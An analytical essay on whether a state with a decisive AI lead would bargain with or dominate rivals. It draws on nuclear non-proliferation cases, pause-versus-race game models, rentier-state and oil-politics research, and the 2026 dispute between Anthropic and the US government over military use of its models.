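After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors dismantled its nuclear facilities, sanctions cut its income, and American and British aircraft patrolled much of the country. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and did not return until late 2002.

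In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq. American investigators concluded the next year that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Suppression had worked, but the US government did not know that when it invaded. Saddam Hussein's denials were hard to believe because he had hidden a biological program until 1995 and wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons.

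The economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel made a similar calculation for Iraq. They estimated that continuing containment from 2003 would have cost the United States nearly $300 billion in present value, and perhaps as much as $700 billion after allowing for risks such as terrorism. The war cost more than either figure, so containment was probably the better choice, even though it was expensive and had no obvious end.

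Iraq also had little reason to cooperate, because a ruler who expects his opponents to overthrow him anyway gains very little by proving he is defenceless. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had given up its weapons, and a law passed in 1998 made it American policy to support Saddam's removal.

AI monitoring might have helped with the first problem by giving Washington better evidence that the weapons were gone, but it would not have helped with the second.

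### What Iran gave up and got back

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program. It reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

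Verification was cheap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the extra cost of monitoring at about €9 million a year, while Davis and his colleagues estimated that containing Iraq cost around $14.5 billion a year. The main concession was sanctions relief, which critics said would help Iran arm its allies in the region. They also objected that some of the limits would expire after ten or fifteen years.

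The agreement failed because the United States left it. Inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed buildings and equipment, and the Pentagon estimated that they had set the program back by up to two years. But Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the 440 kilograms of uranium were, so Washington knew less about the material than it had before the strikes. Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, partly because of its nuclear program.

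Neither approach has permanently solved the problem. Consent achieved more for less money while it lasted, but it depended on successive American governments keeping the agreement. Although suppression did not require Iran to trust anyone, the United States had to keep repeating it.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the largest attempt to secure consent of this kind. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years later.

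The treaty does not promise to protect members from attack. Many countries that might have built nuclear weapons, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, agreed not to while relying on a separate guarantee from the United States, which already had them.

States that gave up nuclear weapons or advanced programs had mixed experiences. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, when it faced fewer threats from abroad and wanted to end its isolation. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for reactor fuel, money and assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 to improve relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to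 keep its bombs.

A similar agreement on AI would have to offer more. Japan could become rich without nuclear weapons, but a country without advanced AI might fall further behind every year. The leader would have to share enough AI to keep other countries prosperous without helping them build dangerous systems. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched it is, but the same AI model may be able to help design both medicines and weapons.

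### When rivals can sabotage the leader too

Rivals could also try to suppress the leader's program. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers other states whether it loses control of the AI, which puts everyone at risk, or keeps control, which lets it dominate everyone else. Other states therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. A leader that expects this should be deterred from seeking dominance.

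Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists because data centres are fairly easy to attack. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let one another see some of what happens inside them. If they are right, a state about to gain a decisive advantage would still need its rivals' acquiescence, and would stop needing it only once it had the advantage.

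Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this could last. Threats against big data centres would lose their force as better algorithms and chips made them unnecessary. The leader could also use AI to fix weaknesses in its software and catch saboteurs. Rivals would then have to threaten missile strikes, which could lead to nuclear war. A government might even bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way there.

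Deterrence also works only if the leader knows what its rivals consider intolerable. A nuclear explosion clearly crosses a line, but AI progress has no equally clear line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that each side would have an incentive to build AI that seeks power over its opponents, and that such AI might be harder for its owner to control. They still think deterrence deserves study because it might allow time for safety research and negotiation.

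### When stopping serves a state's own interest

An agreement would be more stable if each side had its own reasons to stop. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states could have such reasons, because racing to superintelligence could bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. In their example, each of two states gets 10 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. But if racing alone were worth 9 points, it would need to think the chance was greater than one in two.

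*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before a state preferred a moratorium. In its model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or to pause. Racing increases a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. Pausing makes development completely safe, and one state can still win after both have paused.

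C is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the loser does as well as the winner. P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When it is fairly clear how much capability superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas give these conditions for the follower to pause:

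If the leader also pauses: C ≥ 5.18 × W × P − 1

If the leader races: C ≥ 19.73 × W × P − 1

| | Follower pauses if the leader does | Follower pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | C is at least 1.6 | C is at least 8.9 |
| Leader has a 90% chance, winner takes all | C is at least 3.7 | C is at least 16.8 |
| Evenly matched, loser keeps 70% | Always | C is at least 2.0 |
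| Leader has a 90% chance, loser keeps 70% | C is at least 0.4 | C is at least 4.3 |

Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes all. If C is below 1.6, both race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A large lead creates a different danger. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it should pause once C reaches about 1, but the follower will keep racing until C reaches 3.7. By racing while the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion.

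Roussel and colleagues find that greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. They also argue that people's estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023. But these do not show that any government fears a catastrophe more than it wants to win. The paper also cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues accept that there is currently little room for a moratorium.

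The model has only two states, which choose once and cannot take a middle course. In reality, a government could pause for six months, see what its rival did and change its mind. A pause would probably be harder with more countries involved, and the falling cost of training could bring more of them into the race.

### Whether a rival that expects to be dominated would agree

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the leading powers kept their nuclear weapons while other states promised not to build any. A leader in AI that wanted its rivals to stop while it continued would be asking for the same arrangement. In the model, a follower with a 10% chance of winning would accept this only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least 16.8 times as bad as winning would be good. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused a somewhat similar offer, the Baruch Plan, which would have halted its atomic program before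 the United States gave up its bombs.

The leader could make agreement easier by pausing too, which would lower the threshold to 3.7. It could also convince its rival that losing would not be so bad. If the rival expected to keep 70% of the value of winning even if it lost, it would accept a one-sided halt at 4.3 and a mutual one at 0.4. That would require the rival to believe the leader's promises, and the experiences of Iran, Ukraine and Libya have given other governments reasons to doubt such promises.

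As the lead grows, the rival has less hope of catching up, so it may accept a worse offer, but it also has less reason to trust the leader. Suppose the rival thinks racing gives it a 20% chance of preserving its independence. It should accept an agreement that would preserve its independence if it is at least 20% confident that the leader will honour it. Both percentages may fall as the lead widens, and agreement remains possible only if the rival's confidence in the leader stays at least as high as its estimated chance of success by racing.

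The rival could also attack before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Katzke and Futerman think the rival might try a limited strike on data centres or chip factories and hope that fear of nuclear war would keep the leader from escalating. This gives the leader a reason to offer a better deal early, while the rival could still hurt it.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project currently needs huge data centres that satellites can see, and would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI work. Inspectors could therefore check it without learning too many military secrets. They acknowledge that this would become harder if developers needed much less computing power or could spread training across many sites. A leading state that wants a verifiable agreement therefore has reason to seek one soon.

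US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

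Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued its new rule on chips. It is trying to suppress China's AI program and secure China's consent at the same time. This can make sense, because sanctions helped bring Iran into negotiations before 2015. However, the Shenzhen commitments let both countries keep building more powerful AI as fast as they can. China can easily accept them because they do not require it to stay behind.

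## How states behave abroad when their income does not depend on others

A rival deciding whether to halt its AI program has to guess how the leading state would treat it once that state needed almost nothing from abroad. No state has ever been in that position. The closest comparison is a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than taxes on what its population produces. Around thirty countries have depended this heavily on oil and gas in recent decades. Political scientists have studied how their governments treat their own people and, less often, how they behave abroad.

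### Why oil governments need their taxpayers less

The economist Hossein Mahdavy published the first modern study of rentier states in 1970, mostly about Iran. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi 1987) sets out four conditions for a state to count as rentier. Rent, which is income from owning something scarce rather than from working, must dominate the economy. Much of the rent must come from abroad, only a few people can be involved in producing it, and the government must receive most of it. The Arab oil states of the time met all four conditions. Oil supplied more than 90% of their budget revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3% of their workers.

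Such a government mostly hands out money instead of collecting it. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with market value, and other Gulf states later copied him. Most citizens could also expect a government job. Beblawi's co-editor, Giacomo Luciani, called these states allocative and contrasted them with productive states, which depend on what their people make. Beblawi argued that people who pay almost no tax demand much less say in politics.

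The political scientist Michael Ross tested this "rentier effect" in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), along with two other explanations for the lack of democracy in oil states. His later review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Under certain conditions, it also makes violent conflict more likely in low- and middle-income countries.

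### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments pay for schools and roads partly because productive workers generate more tax. If AI did the work, governments could live on taxes from AI companies and would lose this reason to invest in people. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If other rich countries' revenues started to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, the intelligence curse would be taking effect.

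They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries. AI would keep improving and could replace those people too.

Not all oil governments have neglected their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine draw on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had taken power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would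 ever face such a threat.

### From citizens to foreign governments

Drago and Laine write about how governments treat citizens, and Beblawi's theory of the rentier state does not justify extending their argument to foreign policy. In Beblawi's theory, the state can ignore its taxpayers because foreigners are paying it. A Gulf ruler in 1980 depended less on his subjects' work than the Danish prime minister did, but more on foreign customers. AI would free a government from depending on both its citizens and foreigners only if its economy could also do without foreign trade.

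The finding about threats of revolt is easier to apply abroad. Rulers who do not need people's labour may still spend money on people who could overthrow them. Similarly, a state with a decisive AI advantage might keep making concessions to China and Russia, which have nuclear weapons, but stop making concessions to the Netherlands once it could build its own chipmaking machines instead of relying on Dutch ones.

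Drago and Laine's argument also relies on competition between states, in which a government that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind its rivals. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts several AI powers rather than one dominant state, so this pressure would continue. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not face this pressure. It could easily afford to be generous at home and abroad, but no rival would punish it for being selfish.

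### Whether oil exporters bind themselves less

In *Oil and International Cooperation* (2015), Ross and Erik Voeten extended the argument about oil to foreign policy. Governments often join international organisations and accept the authority of outside courts because this reassures foreign investors and opens foreign markets. Ross and Voeten point out that oil exporters can get investment and customers without promising much. State-owned companies from China, India and Malaysia invested heavily in Sudan's oil industry in the 2000s, when Sudan was under international sanctions. Venezuela expropriated 1,087 companies between 2004 and 2011 and still attracted new oil investment.

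Ross and Voeten studied about 170 countries between 1970 and 2006. They compared each country with itself in other years and removed global trends, so permanent differences between, say, Kuwait and Denmark cannot produce the result. The table gives their estimates for countries where oil and gas made up at least half of exports, with the effect of democracy for comparison.

| Measure of cooperation | Average for all countries | Change for a major oil exporter | Change for a democracy |
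|---|---|---|---|
| Memberships of organisations that can bind or pressure their members | 31 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Memberships of organisations that demand little | 19 | −0.8 | About zero |
| Acceptance of compulsory international courts and arbitration (0–100) | 27 | −3.8 | +1.6 |
| Treaties, embassies, UN missions and other political ties (0–100) | 49 | −3.1 | +1.5 |

Oil therefore had at least twice the effect of democracy, which many scholars consider an important cause of international cooperation. The result for undemanding organisations disappeared in some of the other tests. The effect on memberships is small, at one out of 31, but the effect on courts is larger. A country that went from exporting no oil to exporting only oil would lose about 7 points, more than a quarter of the average score. Non-oil exports were associated with more cooperation, so what a country sells seems to matter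 as well as how much it trades.

Ross and Voeten also examined about 1,000 treaties that protect foreign investors. Oil exporters were less likely than other countries to accept compulsory World Bank arbitration of disputes about investments on their own territory, but they showed no clear reluctance to sign treaties that imposed it on their partners. In Ikenberry's account, the United States was similarly one-sided after 1945. An AI-rich leader might likewise support strong international inspections, but only of other countries' data centres.

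Several oil exporters became more cooperative when their income fell or when they expected it to fall. Oil's share of Mexico's exports dropped from 80% to 10% between 1985 and 1999, and in those years Mexico joined the world trade system, a free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada, and the OECD. Indonesia and Malaysia had resisted opening trade with their neighbours but agreed to a regional free-trade area in 1992, after oil prices fell. Venezuela joined the Andean Common Market in 1973 partly because it wrongly believed that its oil would soon run out, which supports Ikenberry's view that leaders accept rules as insurance against decline.

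Ross and Voeten call their evidence about the causes only suggestive. Most of the oil exporters they studied were also small or medium-sized countries deciding whether to accept rules that others had written. A dominant state could rewrite the rules or stop an organisation from working, so its refusal to cooperate would do much more damage.

### Oil and revolutionary leaders

Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, examined 170 countries from 1945 to 2001 to find out whether oil makes states more aggressive. He counted disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and noted which side was trying to change the status quo. Petrostates, where oil exports were worth at least 10% of national output, launched 94% more of these disputes than other states.

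Revolutionary governments accounted for almost all of the difference. Colgan defines these as governments whose leaders came to power through armed force or mass protest and then transformed the country, for example by changing who owned property or how religion related to the state. The table shows how many disputes an otherwise typical state would launch each year.

| | Other governments | Revolutionary governments |
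|---|---|---|
| States without large oil exports | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Petrostates | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Revolutionary governments with little oil started about 0.05 more disputes a year than non-revolutionary ones, and those with a lot of oil started about 0.30 more. Oil made no clear difference among non-revolutionary governments. Over ten years, a revolutionary petrostate would start about four disputes, compared with about one for an ordinary country.

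Colgan's explanation is that oil money lets a leader buy weapons and political support, so he is less likely to lose his job after a failed war. Saddam Hussein gained little from eight years of war with Iran, then lost a war over Kuwait, but stayed in power until a foreign army removed him. But oil also gives leaders reasons to avoid war. Fighting interrupts sales, customers look for other suppliers, and foreign governments can freeze money held abroad. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, threatened to stop selling oil to the United States but never did. Colgan thinks revolutionary leaders are more willing to accept such risks.

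If AI gave a state money and weapons and removed its need for customers, even a cautious government might become more aggressive than ordinary petrostates have been. It would keep the advantages Colgan describes and lose most of the restraints. But a government that wanted little from other countries would still have no reason to threaten them.

Colgan urges some caution because there have been few revolutionary petrostates. They account for only 125 of the 6,407 yearly observations in his data, and most are in the Middle East. Removing any one important country did not change the result, so it does not depend on Iraq or Libya alone. Russia does not fit the pattern well, since its revolution of 1990–91 brought in a government that wanted better relations with the West.

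Oil can also lead to war in other ways. A summary from the Rising Powers Initiative, a research program on foreign policy, links oil to a quarter to a half of all wars between states since 1973. It mentions importers that seek an oil exporter's favour, which makes it harder for countries to act together. Britain did something similar when it sought its own exemption from the ban on Anthropic's models.

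### Whether the resource curse exists

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the idea of a resource curse. Oil states might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, and a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Haber and Menaldo followed countries from 1800 to 2006 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. They concluded that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

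Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the late 1970s. Most of that period contains little evidence, because only four countries produced significant amounts of oil as late as 1949. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also argued that settling the question required comparing the 53 countries with countries that lacked such resources, which had moved much further towards democracy.

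They think the change came when governments took oil profits from companies. Until the late 1960s, seven Western firms kept most of the money from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated the contracts, mostly in the 1970s.

This matters for AI because the profits of the American industry belong to private companies. The government takes a share of some Nvidia chip sales to China, but it still relies mainly on taxing people. If Andersen and Ross are right, a huge AI industry might not change the government's behaviour much until the government could fund itself from the proceeds.

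The curse also has exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours. The Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* reports that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain introduced a 5% sales tax, which rentier theory does not predict. The Emirati scholar Abdulkhaleq Abdulla now calls the Gulf economies "post-rentier", according to the Belfer Center (2026). However, the Center's own study describes a productive economy in the region as a distant prospect.

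### Kuwait, Norway and Libya

Even where oil frees a government from depending on its taxpayers, it does not determine its foreign policy. Kuwait became independent in June 1961, and Iraq claimed the country within a week. Britain sent troops to protect it, and by the end of the year Kuwait had created a fund to lend money to other Arab states. After Iraq invaded in 1990, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia each contributed about $16 billion to the American-led war that drove it out. Qatar spent more than $1 billion on an air base that it later opened to American forces. Hagerdal (2021) describes Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as conservative powers that have started few disputes and remained close American allies.

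The Gulf states were rich but feared their neighbours, so they used their money to win allies. The protection those allies provide has limits. Israel bombed Hamas officials in Qatar in September 2025 even though Qatar hosts an American base, and President Trump then promised to treat any attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. Gulf governments have been less cautious towards weaker opponents. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates began bombing Yemen in 2015, and in 2017 they joined Bahrain and Egypt in cutting off Qatar for more than three years.

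Norway joined NATO in 1949, two decades before it found its first large oil field, and stayed in after becoming rich. Its voters rejected membership in the European Community in 1972 and the European Union in 1994. Ross and Voeten attribute this partly to oil, since Europe needed Norwegian energy and was unlikely to shut Norway out. But both votes were close, and farmers and fishermen had their own reasons to oppose membership. Switzerland and Iceland, which have no oil, have also stayed out of the EU. Norway follows most of the EU's market rules anyway, under a separate agreement that gives it no vote on them.

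Drago and Laine credit Norway's success at home to the institutions it had before the oil: a stable democracy since 1905 and an honest, capable civil service. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Similarly, a country used to keeping agreements with other states may continue to keep them even when it no longer needs to. Norway is only one case, though, and having the Soviet Union as a neighbour may have given it another reason to cooperate.

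Libya and Kuwait used their oil money very differently. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in a coup in 1969. According to Colgan, Gaddafi's government fought four border wars against Chad and supported insurgents and terrorists in at least thirty countries. Kuwait had at least as much oil and weaponry but never behaved like this.

Libya eventually changed its behavior because it still needed other countries. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. The UN imposed sanctions when Libya would not hand over two suspects, and later froze some Libyan money abroad and banned sales of certain oil equipment to Libya. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 and agreed in 2003 to pay the victims' families up to $2.7 billion. Sanctions like these would achieve much less against a state that made its own equipment and kept its wealth at home.

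### Where AI differs from oil

Oil exporters depend on ships crossing seas they do not control. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative concludes that the United States has more power to coerce others through the oil market than the producers do, because it dominates the sea. Fear of invasion also restrains exporters, as Kuwait's history shows. A leading AI power would probably have the strongest navy and need no protector. The Gulf states' good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that such a power would behave well.

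An AI exporter might, however, have less power over its customers than an oil exporter does. Countries must keep buying oil because they burn it and cannot easily store years of supply. Countries that use AI through an American company's data centres similarly depend on a continuous service. But a model they have downloaded keeps working after the seller cuts them off, as long as they have chips to run it. Open-weight models from China therefore give customers some protection against an American supplier, though they would give much less if the best models improved so quickly that older ones soon became useless.

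Producing AI also takes more cooperation than producing oil, so in this respect the United States is much less like Kuwait than the analogy suggests. An oil state can hire foreign companies to drill, and it still has the oil if they leave. Today's AI companies need foreign chips, revenue from customers and a small number of highly skilled people who could take their knowledge elsewhere.

Beblawi's definition also excludes rent earned inside a country, however large, because somebody at home has to produce the wealth that pays it. Such a country therefore needs a productive population. A fully automated economy would not, because machines would be the producers. The analogy is therefore weak for a partly automated country and becomes stronger as machines replace more people.

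### What to expect from an AI-rich leader

Suppose AI came to pay for most of the leading state's government and freed it from foreign suppliers. If the analogy with oil holds, the state would stay in organisations that required little of it, avoid new compulsory courts and inspections, and prefer treaties that bound its partners more than itself. These changes should follow the rise in its AI income and partly reverse if that income fell, as they did in Mexico. Colgan's findings suggest that its use of force would depend heavily on who governed it. A government that had seized power and wanted to remake the world would be far more dangerous than one content with the existing order.

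The theory would look wrong if a government that got a third of its revenue from AI, and expected to keep its lead, accepted new limits that outsiders could enforce. It would also look wrong if AI-rich states kept behaving much like equally powerful states without AI income, though that comparison may be impossible if only one state ever gets so far ahead.

Withdrawals from international bodies would not by themselves confirm the theory. The United States stopped accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the mid-1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization. AI income cannot explain either decision. Anyone attributing later withdrawals to AI income would have to show that they became more frequent as the government's AI income grew, and that a change of president did not explain them better.

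## What could take the place of the lost incentive

Oil money made governments less willing to accept outside courts, but it did not make Norway or Kuwait aggressive. A state that no longer needed others might still have other reasons to leave them alone. In the opening example, automation made domination worth 90 points to the leader and the bargain 70, so these reasons would have to be worth more than 20 points. They would also have to keep their value once the lead was complete.

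### Fear of attack on the way to dominance

A rival that expects to be dominated may attack while it still can. In the standard model of preventive war, which *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) extends, a declining state attacks unless war would do it too much harm. The rising state therefore gains by convincing its rivals that they will survive its rise.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might show restraint, by which they mean deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They recommend that the United States consider restraint in its own interest, since war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if it won. They note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for winning a war.

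Partial reassurance can be enough. Suppose a rival would lose 100 points if the United States crushed it, but could prevent this by attacking American data centres now and losing 30 points. It should attack if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 30%. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to crush the rival. If the rival gives each of these an 80% chance, the overall chance is 51%, and it attacks. If American policy lowers only the last figure, to 40%, the overall chance falls to 26%, and the rival holds back.

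Lowering that last figure is difficult for two reasons. The first is what Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. How a state behaves now, and what it would now lose by breaking its word, may be poor evidence of what it would do with far more power. A deposit of $100 billion would be a serious pledge today but a trivial one for an economy a hundred times larger. The second is the "type shift" problem, that a state's intentions can change. Voters may elect someone more aggressive, or power may corrupt the people already in office. No official has ever held that much power, so nobody has a record of using it well.

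Sacrifices meant to signal restraint do not help much either. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it hopes to reach dominance unharmed and then exploit it. If avoiding war is worth 20 points to a restrained state and 100 to an aggressive one, the aggressive one will match any sacrifice the restrained one is willing to make.

States also keep promises to protect their reputations, but Patell and Guest think the international damage from a bad reputation "could become negligible" for a state that had outgrown the international system. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. They think one drawback would remain, because the United States would have to rule "as a tyrannical global hegemon rather than as a beacon of prosperity" when it could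 have overtaken its rivals peacefully. But they think this is probably too small a drawback to make a promise believable by itself.

Fear of preventive war gives the leading state a reason to seem restrained only until it is safe from attack. The fear would restrain the state after that only if, while still afraid, it had done something it could not easily undo, such as building AI that refuses to help with conquest.

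### When generosity costs almost nothing

Great wealth might weaken the motive to dominate. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources, cooperating would be a safer way to become better off than fighting over them. If the American economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be about two and a half times what the whole world produces today.

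Drexler's argument depends on how much the economy grows. The essay version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* accepts that growth of 50% would leave strong incentives to be greedy, because one side could still gain a lot by taking 90% of the total.

Whether a state would share also depends on the risk of failure. Suppose two states start with equal wealth, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. Each can accept half of the new total or try to take 90%, and a state that tries and fails keeps only what it had at the start. If total wealth has grown by 50%, trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below about 59%. If it has grown a thousandfold, the chance of failure must be below about 8%. Growth makes states much more cautious because they have more to lose. But a state with a complete lead would have almost no chance of failing, so on these assumptions it would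 still take the 90%.

The leading state would need some other reason to share, though a weak one might be enough. If its citizens cared even slightly about foreigners, they could make those foreigners rich without noticing the expense.

In the opening comparison, T stands for everything the leader concedes in a bargain. Suppose that 20 of its 30 points are material, such as aid and protection, and the other 10 are limits on how the leader may use its power. After hundredfold growth, the material part feels like 0.2 points, but the limits may be just as unwelcome as before. T is then 10.2, and domination still wins, by 90 to 89.8. If the leader minded the limits half as much, T would be 5.2 and the bargain would win comfortably. The result depends almost entirely on the concessions that money can't measure. (Wealth would also make robots and bribes easier to afford, so the cost of domination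 might fall further too.)

Some things cannot be shared, however rich everyone becomes. Only one state can be the most powerful, and it does not have final control if another government can veto its decisions. Similarly, if two governments claim Taiwan, only one can have it.

Some forms of wealth are also dangerous to give away. A country with its own robot factories could use them to make weapons, so a nervous leader might share medicines and houses but keep the factories and the best AI. Such generosity would protect foreigners' living standards much better than their independence.

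### Citizens who fear their own government

A government that nobody abroad can resist may also frighten its own citizens. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, James Madison warned that the means of defence against foreign danger had always been "the instruments of tyranny at home". Between 1945 and 1975, for instance, American intelligence agencies collected copies of telegrams entering and leaving the United States, including many that Americans had sent.

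In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney places this fear in a tradition that runs from classical antiquity through the founding of the United States. According to what he calls republican security theory, people are safe only when something restrains violence. Anarchy lacks such restraints, and in a hierarchy the ruler escapes them. Deudney calls the alternative, in which people and institutions restrain one another, "negarchy". He argues that technology has enlarged the area over which people need this mutual restraint, and that since the invention of nuclear weapons, political liberty has required new kinds of union across the whole world.

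If he is right, Americans who wanted to remain free would have a selfish reason to limit their government's power over foreigners. But Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, complains that the book does not explain how to reach a world government without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy. Many states have also kept their own citizens fairly free while dominating other people. Britain gave many more men the vote in 1867 and 1884 while it ruled India without Indians' consent.

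The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the American government tests whether domestic opponents would protect foreigners. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's contracts let the military use its models to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but barred other uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. In late February and early March, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

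Anthropic took a considerable commercial risk, but mostly to protect Americans. Its limit on surveillance did not cover foreigners, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that he believed in using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". The limit on autonomous weapons could have protected foreigners too, but Anthropic mainly argued for it on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough, and that argument will weaken as models improve.

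Anthropic also could not enforce its limits. They existed only in the contract, and the company could not see directly how the military used its models. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to drop the limits. In May the Pentagon announced agreements that allowed "any lawful use", according to the Miami Herald. DW lists seven signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. One company's refusal therefore did little to stop the government, though a refusal by all of them would have been much harder to get around.

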